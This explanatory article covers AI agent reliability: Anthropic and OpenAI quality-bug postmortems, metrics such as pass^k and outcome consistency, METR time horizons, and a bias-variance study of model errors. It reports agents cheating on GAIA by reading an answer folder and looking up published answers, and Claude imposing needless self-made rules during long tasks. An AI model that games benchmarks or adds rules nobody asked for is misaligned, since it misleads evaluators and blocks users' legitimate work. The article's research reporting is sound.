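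Anthropic attributed other complaints to excessive caution. During a long task, Claude can set itself extra rules and keep following them after they have stopped being useful. Anthropic regards this as a problem to fix, unlike the restrictions it had added deliberately. A user reading the replies would have had trouble telling the two apart.

### Bugs that resembled ordinary variation

In early August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had worsened. Anthropic at first found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

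One was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some short requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. This affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the systems spread load between servers unintentionally increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

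The errors were unevenly spread among those users, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some people got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

A separate misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

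The remaining bug looked most like chance. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different parts sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable. In August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code to solve the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. An evaluator who saw only the replies might have mistaken the failures for ordinary sampling variation.

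Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. At first, the routing error would have changed an average score very little. Even if all of the 0.8 percent of requests it affected had failed, a score of 80 percent would have fallen only to 79.4, a drop of about a third of a standard error on a test of 500 questions. The test would need about 35,000 questions for a drop that small to reach three standard errors. The real effect was probably smaller, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

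Under the same assumption, the score at 16 percent would fall to about 67 percent, far outside the control limits. But a test could detect this only if its requests went through the affected servers at the right time. The engineers also had no clear way to connect the complaints with recent changes, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited their access to users' conversations.

Separate scores for each group of servers would have made the problem easier to find. If misrouted requests succeeded half the time, a sample of 100 from the wrong servers would score around 50 percent. The standard error for 100 requests at the usual 80 percent success rate is 4 points, so the drop would be 7.5 standard errors, even if the average over all traffic had hardly moved.

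According to its incident report *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had deployed a mitigation for each cause by 12 September, more than five weeks after the routing error first appeared. It replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact but slightly less efficient calculation. It also added a test for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

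### Later postmortems

Complaints about Claude Code in March 2026 were again hard to distinguish from ordinary variation at first. Besides the reduced reasoning, Anthropic found a bug in a change meant to speed up resuming old sessions. The program was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, but it did so on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

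In April, Anthropic tried to correct a quality deviation in its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote at great length. It added an instruction limiting final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline, but after the release, the instruction caused a 3 percent drop on one of a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after introducing it.

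A single drop of that size is weak evidence. If a developer runs 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 percent. Anthropic doesn't report how many questions the evaluation contained. But the drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and removing one instruction had little downside. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes these instructions, and says it will introduce risky changes gradually.

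It also wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took a similar step when it investigated complaints about its programming agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes how the company moved employees to the setup that customers used and planned more evaluations across different combinations of hardware.

OpenAI had to correct further problems in September 2026, after users complained about its model Astra in Codex. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) reports that, according to the head of the Codex product, some servers were misconfigured and gave measurably worse results. An optional experiment with how the model managed its context, which affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users, could also make it stop early or reply to old messages. OpenAI also found that some skills, which are reusable instructions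 for the agent, had been written for earlier models and activated too often or kept Astra from checking its work.

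## How is consistent performance measured?

An error bar shows how precisely evaluators know an agent's average success rate, but agents with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose two agents each handle 60 percent of the airline's requests correctly. The steady agent always solves the same 60 requests out of every 100 and fails on the other 40. The erratic agent has a 60 percent chance of success on every request, so a customer who calls twice about the same problem may get two different answers. If evaluators run each request only once, both agents score about 60 percent, however many requests the test contains.

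The airline could find out which requests the steady agent gets wrong and send those to its staff. It couldn't do this with the erratic agent, because every request is equally likely to go wrong. Evaluators have to run the same request several times to tell the two agents apart.

### Success once or success every time

Researchers who test code-writing models often run each problem repeatedly and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. This metric suits programming because an automatic test can pick out a working program. It also suits measuring the risk of criminal misuse, because an attacker can keep generating attacks until one works. It is less suited to tasks like handling refund requests, where the customer usually gets only one run.

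*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, proposed pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. If an agent succeeds on 90 percent of its runs and the runs are independent, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. Its pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds, is 1 − 0.1⁸, or practically 100 percent.

Evaluators average both measures over tasks, and this separates the steady agent from the erratic one:

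| Agent | One run | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |

To estimate pass^k for a task, evaluators run it n times, count the successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. The airline's agent granted the same valid refund in seven runs out of ten. Ten runs form 120 groups of three, and 35 of those contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 29 percent. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.7 would give 34 percent, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

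In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 percent of tau-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding at the same task in all eight attempts, was about 25 percent. If the agent had had the same 61 percent chance on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2 percent. GPT-4o therefore handled some tasks reliably but succeeded on others only some of the time. Part of the variation came from the test itself, because a language model plays the customer and words the same request differently each time.

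*SEATauBench* (2026), one of many successors to *τ-bench*, tests agents in Southeast Asian languages. It divides pass^3 by the ordinary success rate to separate consistency from success. The steady agent would get a ratio of 1 and the erratic agent 0.36. But an agent that always solved the same one task in a hundred and always failed the rest would also get 1, so the ratio means little without the success rate.

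### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measure how much an agent's runs agree with one another, whether or not the agent is right. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. They divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1, which gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². They then average this score over all tasks.

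For the steady agent, p is 1 on some tasks and 0 on the others. Both values give a score of 1, so its outcome consistency is 1. For the erratic agent, p is 0.6 on every task, so its outcome consistency is 0.2², or 0.04.

An agent that failed on every run of every task would also have an outcome consistency of 1. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online leaderboard, lists 15 agents. The least accurate succeeds on 16.7 percent of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, which is higher than the 0.71 of an agent that succeeds on 71.1 percent.

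Too few runs make agents look more consistent than they are. The erratic agent will sometimes succeed on all five runs of a task by luck, and that task then scores 1. On average, a score from K runs exceeds the true value by 4p(1 − p)/K. With five runs, the excess for the erratic agent is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 5, or 0.19, so its expected score is about 0.23 instead of 0.04. With ten runs, its expected score is about 0.14.

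If the runs are independent, evaluators can remove this bias by multiplying the score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1. A score of 0.85 from five runs becomes about 0.81, and 0.55 becomes about 0.44. The Princeton researchers left the score uncorrected because they wanted to describe the runs they observed, not estimate a wider population. This doesn't affect the ranking of agents that all had five runs, but it would distort a comparison with a study that used ten.

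The preprint's version of the score had a worse problem because it used a variance formula meant for small samples. For any five results that included both successes and failures, the formula gave a variance 25 percent larger than the figure the researchers divided it by, so the score came out negative and their software replaced it with 0. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same 0 as one that succeeded three times, whereas the corrected formula gives 0.36 and 0.04. Four readers independently reported the mistake. *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30 to 75 percent for outcome consistency, which is not comparable with the corrected scores.

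### Consistent steps and costs

Two successful runs can take different routes. Suppose that on one run the airline's agent looks up the booking, reads the refund rules, checks the customer's identity and pays the refund. On another run it takes the same actions but reads the rules before it looks up the booking. Rabanser and colleagues compare the mix of actions separately from their order. These runs have the same mix, so they score 1 for distribution consistency. For sequence consistency, the researchers count the edits needed to turn one list of actions into the other and divide by the length of the longer list. Here that is two edits divided by four actions, so the score is 0.5.

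Reading the rules early does no harm, but a run in which the agent paid the refund before checking the customer's identity would also differ from the original by two edits and score 0.5. An auditor can see from the score that the order varies, but has to read the transcripts to learn whether the variation matters. Princeton's *Methodology* limits both comparisons to successful runs, because failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons.

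Resource consistency covers costs, time and the number of calls to other software. For each of these, the researchers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They average the results and convert the average, x, into a score of e⁻ˣ. For cost alone, a mean of 10 cents and a standard deviation of 5 cents would give an x of 0.5 and a score of 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on another run of the same request, which would make budgeting very hard.

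The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, trajectories and resources. An agent that always succeeds but uses an unpredictable amount of resources can therefore score the same as one that sometimes fails but uses a predictable amount.

### Robustness to faults and rewording

Repeated runs under identical conditions don't show how accurate an agent is when conditions change. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues divide the agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its accuracy under normal ones, and cap the result at 1. If the airline's agent handles 80 percent of requests correctly under normal conditions and 72 percent after someone rewords them, its prompt robustness is 0.90.

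Because the ratio compares totals, it can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose rewording makes the agent fail on eight requests it had handled correctly and succeed on eight it had got wrong. Its robustness would be 1, even though 16 customers would get a different result.

The researchers altered the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o write five new versions of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users produce. They changed the format of the data, for example by writing a flight's departure time as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00 and renaming the fields in its record. They also injected faults such as timeouts, server errors and refused connections into 20 percent of the agents' calls to tools and other software.

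The fault test may be milder than it sounds. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of recovery. If the experiment worked that way, a lasting fault reached the agent in only about 2 percent of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

### Predictability

An agent that fails often can still be useful if its stated confidence shows when to check its work. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. They scored these ratings in three ways.

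Calibration measures how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate. An agent that reports 80 percent confidence should be right about 80 percent of the time. One way to score calibration is to group tasks into ten bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual success in each band, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1.

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score, which reflects both discrimination and calibration, is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

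The table shows three hypothetical agents that each succeed on 70 percent of requests:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% every time | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 95% when right, 30% when wrong | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The agent that always reports 70 percent has perfect calibration, but its ratings don't help the airline decide which refunds to check. The agent in the bottom row has worse calibration but is far more useful, because staff could find all the mistakes by reviewing every decision with a confidence below 50 percent.

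A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, objects that language models' reports of their own confidence are poorly calibrated and depend on the wording of the question. Rabanser and colleagues reply that most users have no practical alternative. Companies that sell access to frontier models usually don't expose their internal calculations, and training a separate predictor requires labelled data for each model. The study therefore measures the confidence signal that a business such as the airline could get, which may be worse than the best possible one.

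Another limitation of the Brier score is that it rises with accuracy even if the agent's confidence ratings stay the same. An agent that always claimed 95 percent confidence would score 0.28 if it succeeded on 20 percent of tasks and 0.91 if it succeeded on 90 percent. The Brier score is the only predictability measure in the study's overall reliability score, so the overall score isn't fully independent of accuracy.

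### What did two years of models show?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 verified airline tasks from tau-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. They set the temperature to zero for models that allowed it.

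Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that tau-bench's fixed set of tools and rules makes consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open web tasks can go wrong in more ways.

Calibration improved clearly, especially in Claude models, and so did compliance with safety rules. Discrimination stagnated or got worse on GAIA, so newer models estimated their overall success rate better without getting better at identifying their own failures. On tau-bench, discrimination generally improved, but the models' confidence ratings were still of little use for choosing which results to trust, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did noticeably better than random selection.

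Most models scored close to the maximum for robustness to faults and changes in format, but they had more trouble with rewording. Most frontier models handled it on tau-bench, while several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search.

Outcome consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think this may be because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Agents' mix of actions varied less between runs than the order of those actions, and their use of computing resources varied widely, particularly on GAIA.

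Agents that nearly always fail and agents that nearly always succeed both score well on outcome consistency, so a model can become much better without its score changing much. For any agent, pass^2 equals the success rate minus (1 − C)/4, where C is the corrected outcome consistency. On Princeton's leaderboard, the most accurate agent succeeds on 80.0 percent of tasks and has an uncorrected consistency of 0.85, while the least accurate succeeds on 16.7 percent and has an uncorrected consistency of 0.80. Their pass^2 values are about 75 percent and 10 percent, despite their similar consistency scores.

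Temperature may also have affected the trend. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, don't let users set the temperature, so the researchers left them on their default settings. Several of the newest models are reasoning models, and their runs may include random sampling that the older models' runs did not, which would make the newer models look less consistent. The researchers also warn that temperature zero may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to do their best work.

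With 26 tasks, small differences on tau-bench mean little. If an agent goes from five successes to three on a single task, its outcome consistency falls by 0.04.

By contrast, the Brier score's dependence on accuracy strengthens the main finding. On the leaderboard, predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, a much wider spread than for consistency or robustness. Accuracy rose over the two years, which should have raised the overall reliability score, but that score improved only slightly.

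Princeton added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to its leaderboard after the preprint. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The leaderboard doesn't yet include Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether the gap between accuracy and reliability has narrowed since May 2026.

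For the final version, the researchers also closed off three ways for agents to cheat on GAIA. Agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, could see the benchmark's name in file paths, and in many cases went straight to websites that published the answers. An agent that looks up the answer every time seems both accurate and consistent. The researchers also found that a missing software component had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, failures that would have received a perfect score under the consistency formula.

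### The success rate behind a capability claim

A claim that an agent "can do" a task leaves out how often it succeeds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes success rate in its measure of capability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given probability. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve for the probability of success against the logarithm of the human time. The 50 and 80 percent horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities.

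The length of task a model is credited with completing depends heavily on the success rate required. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, quotes METR's original results for GPT-5, which gave it a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50 percent success rate and 25 minutes, less than a fifth as long, at 80 percent.

Extending the same curve gives a horizon of about 9 minutes at a 90 percent success rate and about half a minute at 99 percent. The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises, but these figures are too uncertain to use as estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If so, a small change in an agent's success rate could change its horizon a lot within that range,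 which includes GPT-5's 80 percent horizon.

Newer models have much longer horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR, where she works, estimated the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She doesn't take the figure literally, because the test contains few very long tasks. METR (2026) had warned that relatively few of its tasks were too hard for the latest models.

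METR released a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, although they still fall short of people on work that requires judgement.

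Success rates on a company's own work can be much lower. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 percent in March. The Russian news site iXBT gives these figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79 percent for monitoring model training but only 25 percent for writing code to run and serve models.

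In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmarks favour tidy tasks whose answers a program can check, and that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work has grown far more slowly than forecasts predicted. The comparison is inexact because employees choose which tasks to give the agents. OpenAI warns that they may have chosen different tasks as the models improved, so the trend in its figures may reflect changes in the work as well as in the agents.

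Even an 80 percent horizon doesn't measure consistency, because it averages success over many tasks. An agent could reach 80 percent by always solving the same four tasks in five, or by solving every task four times in five. This distinction also explains why *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, appears to disagree with the Princeton study. It attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, but its use of "reliability" includes making fewer mistakes, which Rabanser and colleagues would mostly count as accuracy.

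### Objections to measuring reliability separately

According to Rabanser and colleagues, accuracy guarantees reliability only when it is perfect. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it could state 100 percent confidence every time and be right. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate agents can differ in reliability as much as the steady and the erratic agent do.

The objection is partly right well before accuracy reaches 100 percent, because an agent with average success rate a can't have a true outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². At 80 percent accuracy the minimum is 0.36, so measuring consistency still provides a good deal of information about the agent. At 99 percent the minimum is 0.96, so measuring it separately adds little.

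In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that autonomous agents in high-stakes work need accuracy between 99.9 and 99.999 percent before reliability stops being a concern. For an airline that decides 10,000 refunds a month, 99 percent accuracy means 100 wrong decisions a month, 99.9 percent means 10, and 99.999 percent means about one a year. The researchers doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach such levels, but present this as a prediction.

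They also concede that progress in reliability may not be slow, even though it is slower than progress in accuracy. Extending a straight line through the preprint's results would put agents at perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so that going from 99 to 99.9 percent would take as much effort as going from 90 to 99. The study's results don't test that expectation, since none of the agents was near 99 percent overall.

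Another objection is that people don't always want consistency. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless. Rabanser and colleagues answer that evaluators can give a measure less weight or leave it out when it conflicts with the system's purpose. The tool can also produce different ideas each time and still score 1 for outcome consistency, if success means producing a usable list and it does so on every run. Varying its working methods would lower only its trajectory consistency score.

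The study's narrow evidence is a more serious weakness. It uses two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps. The PREreview reviewer points out that businesses mainly improve reliability through the scaffold, for example by adding retries, fallbacks and human approval steps. A better scaffold could therefore change an agent's scores even if the model stayed the same. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to test agents in Claude Code and Codex. Until then, the results describe particular combinations of model and scaffold, and may not reflect the limits of the models themselves.

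The reviewer also questions the equal weights in the overall score and asks whether some measures overlap, which would make the score count the same property twice. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to look at the individual measures that matter for their application. That seems better for an airline, which may care far more about contradictory refund decisions than about whether each decision costs 5 cents or 10.

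Reliability in the classical sense is the probability that a system works without failure, and none of these scores measures it. Rabanser and colleagues say that nobody has yet settled what counts as a failure for an open-ended agent, which requests it will face, or which conditions it must work in. They offer their scores as provisional measurements, and note that software reliability engineering also began by counting defects before it had formal models. An airline with a narrow service and well-defined operating limits can already specify the failures, requests and conditions itself and estimate the classical probability directly.

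### How reliable must an agent be when nobody checks it?

Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring higher reliability from agents with more autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they would not accept it for unattended work.

The airline can turn this into a minimum standard for the agent. It can tolerate wrong denials in at most 2 percent of refund requests, or 200 a month. If a staff member reviews every decision and catches nine wrong denials in ten, the agent can wrongly deny up to 20 percent of requests and the airline will still stay within its limit. If nobody reviews the decisions, the agent's own limit is 2 percent. The airline should also measure how many mistakes the reviewer actually catches, because if it's only half, the agent's limit falls to 4 percent.

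Inconsistency can even be useful when answers can be checked. If a programmer can test each answer and ask for up to three attempts, the erratic agent solves 1 − 0.4³ of the tasks, or about 94 percent. The steady agent still solves 60 percent, because asking again doesn't help. If nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, extra attempts don't help with either agent, and the steady one is preferable because the airline can at least learn where it fails. Evaluators should look at pass@k when something reliably checks the results, and at pass^k when every result takes effect.

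The airline could have staff take over only the decisions the agent is least confident about. Suppose the agent would wrongly deny 2,000 of the 10,000 requests, and staff take over the 3,000 decisions with the lowest confidence ratings. If those 3,000 include 1,800 of the wrong denials and staff correct them all, 200 remain and the airline meets its limit. If the ratings are unrelated to whether a decision is correct, staff will see only about 600 of the wrong denials, and about 1,400 will reach customers. On tau-bench's airline tasks, most models' ratings were close to uninformative, so an airline should test this arrangement on its own requests before relying on it.

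Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to real service, but they don't propose particular numbers. For the airline, a minimum for consistency would be useful mainly alongside a limit on wrong decisions, because an agent that denied every refund would be perfectly consistent.

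## Does it matter whether failures are random or systematic?

If an agent wrongly denies a refund at random, the customer can often get it by asking again. Suppose two agents each decide 10,000 valid refund requests a month and deny 500 of them. One makes its mistakes at random, so every request has a 5 percent chance of denial. The other denies all 500 requests from customers who booked through a partner website. If every customer who was denied asks once more, the first agent will deny about 25 of them again, while the second will deny all 500.

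The partner-website denials are a systematic failure, which recurs in the same form under the same conditions, so engineers can check a fix with a few partner bookings. A fix for random failures is harder to check, because a request that failed yesterday will probably succeed today even without a fix.

Alignment researchers also care about the difference because they have long worried about a very capable AI that pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Its failures would be systematic, because its actions would keep pushing towards the same wrong result. An AI that fails at random can also do serious damage, but its mistakes don't serve a common goal.

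In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether language models' failures are mostly random or mostly systematic, and how the balance changes as models get larger and tasks get longer.

### Bias and variance

They use a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the target. Variance measures how much the answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually calculate both by training a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues keep one trained model and ask it the same question repeatedly. They call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if every error is repeatable and 1 if all the error comes from variance.

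Suppose the airline repeatedly gives two models the same ten multiple-choice questions about its refund rules. Each question has options A to D, and A is always correct. Both models are right 70 percent of the time. The fixed model always picks A on seven of the questions and always picks B on the other three. On every question, the scattering model picks A on 70 percent of runs and B, C and D on 10 percent each.

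The error is the sum of the squared differences between the model's answer and the target, with A written as (1, 0, 0, 0) and B as (0, 1, 0, 0). A correct answer has an error of 0, and a wrong one has an error of 1² + 1², or 2. Both models are wrong on 30 percent of runs, so each has an average error of 0.6.

The scattering model's average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Its squared bias is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1², or 0.12, and the remaining 0.48 of its error is variance. The fixed model never varies, so all of its error is bias.

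| Model | Accuracy | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 70% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Scattering | 70% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.8 |

A model's errors can be biased even if it doesn't repeat the same mistake. If the correct answer is A, a model that chose evenly among B, C and D would have a squared bias of 1.33 out of an error of 2, so its error-incoherence would be only a third. Its answers would be unpredictable, but asking again would never produce the right one.

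Because bias is the distance from the target, a mistake in the answer key also shows up as bias.

Hägele and colleagues mostly use a version of the formula based on the logarithms of probabilities, but they found the same general pattern with the squared version above.

### What did the experiments test?

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, in sizes of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers did the work in summer 2025, so the results may not hold for later models. They collected at least 30 samples for each question, from several kinds of task:

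- GPQA contains difficult science questions and MMLU contains general-knowledge questions, all multiple-choice. The researchers put ten different sets of worked examples in front of each question and ran each version three times.
- In SWE-bench, agents fix real software problems, and automatic tests check the result. The researchers recorded which tests each run passed. A test that passed in 24 of 30 runs had an error of 0.2, of which 0.04 was bias and 0.16 was variance. A test that failed every time had an error of 1, all of it bias.
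- A set of safety questions asked models about matters such as whether they would accept being disconnected. For open-ended answers, which had no agreed target, the researchers converted the text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning and measured only how much these varied.
- In a synthetic task, they trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical bowl.

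The clearest result was that, on every kind of task where it could be measured, error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. Bias and variance both grew with reasoning length, but variance grew faster. The same trend appeared on SWE-bench, where length was measured by the number of actions. Answers to the open-ended safety questions also generally varied more when the models reasoned for longer.

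When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between the two options on almost every sample. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset. An evaluator who had asked only once could have reported either answer as the model's attitude.

The results for model size were mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions a smaller share of their error came from variance. On the hardest questions that share stayed level or rose with model size, although the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions. In the synthetic task, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

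Hägele and colleagues also include an earlier survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, people and institutions, five ranked these by intelligence, and six ranked them by how coherent their behaviour was. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is evidence about people's impressions, and it adds little to the measurements.

### Does taking several answers help?

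If failures are random, combining several runs should reduce them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as statistical theory predicts, while bias stayed the same.

For the scattering model, averaging four runs would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and the total error from 0.60 to 0.24. A majority vote would help even more, since A would win an outright majority of nine runs about 90 percent of the time. Repeated runs would not help the fixed model, because it would get the same three questions wrong each time.

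Voting can also make a model less accurate when its wrong answers agree with one another. If a model is right on 40 percent of runs and makes the same mistake on all the others, a majority vote over nine runs will be right only about 27 percent of the time. If its mistakes were spread evenly over three wrong options, each would get 20 percent of the votes, and the right answer would win with enough runs.

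Failures are often systematic, and majority voting may not correct them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), a study of how well models check mathematical reasoning, voting lowered one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores on altered problems from 76 to 32 percent.

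Repeating a question is a common way to detect errors, since a model's answers should vary if it is guessing. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, an evaluator who treats agreement between runs as evidence of correctness will miss the error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such errors were at least as frequent in larger models as in smaller ones, and that four representative detection methods performed poorly on them.

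Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model to the same problem matched 51 percent of the time with reasoning on and 38 percent with it off. Wrong answers also matched more often with reasoning on in every other comparison, across both models and five benchmarks. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the two effects offset each other, so voting improved accuracy by about the same amount with reasoning on or off.

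This may not conflict with the finding that longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors, because the studies compared different things. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning. Althoubi also measured only whether wrong answers matched one another, which can increase along with error-incoherence. Suppose a model stops guessing evenly among the wrong answers B, C and D and starts to pick the correct answer, A, half the time and B the other half. The chance that two wrong answers match rises from a third to 1, and error-incoherence rises from a third to a half.

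Combining runs is less useful for agents, whose actions may be irreversible. The airline can generate nine draft refund decisions and send the most common one, but if an agent deletes a customer's records in one run, comparing that run with others won't restore them.

### Objections to the "hot mess" argument

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future AI systems may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't claim that such an AI would be safe.

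The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence is only a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1, but that score wouldn't show that the model was harmless. A broken model that always gave the same answer would score 0.

An agent can have a higher error-incoherence ratio than another and also more systematic error. Suppose one agent has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.01, while a second has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.90. The second agent's error-incoherence is 90 percent, against 50 percent for the first, but its squared bias is ten times as large. The ratio also doesn't measure how much harm the errors cause. To judge whether the second agent is more dangerous, an evaluator needs the absolute squared bias and variance, as well as the severity of the failures.

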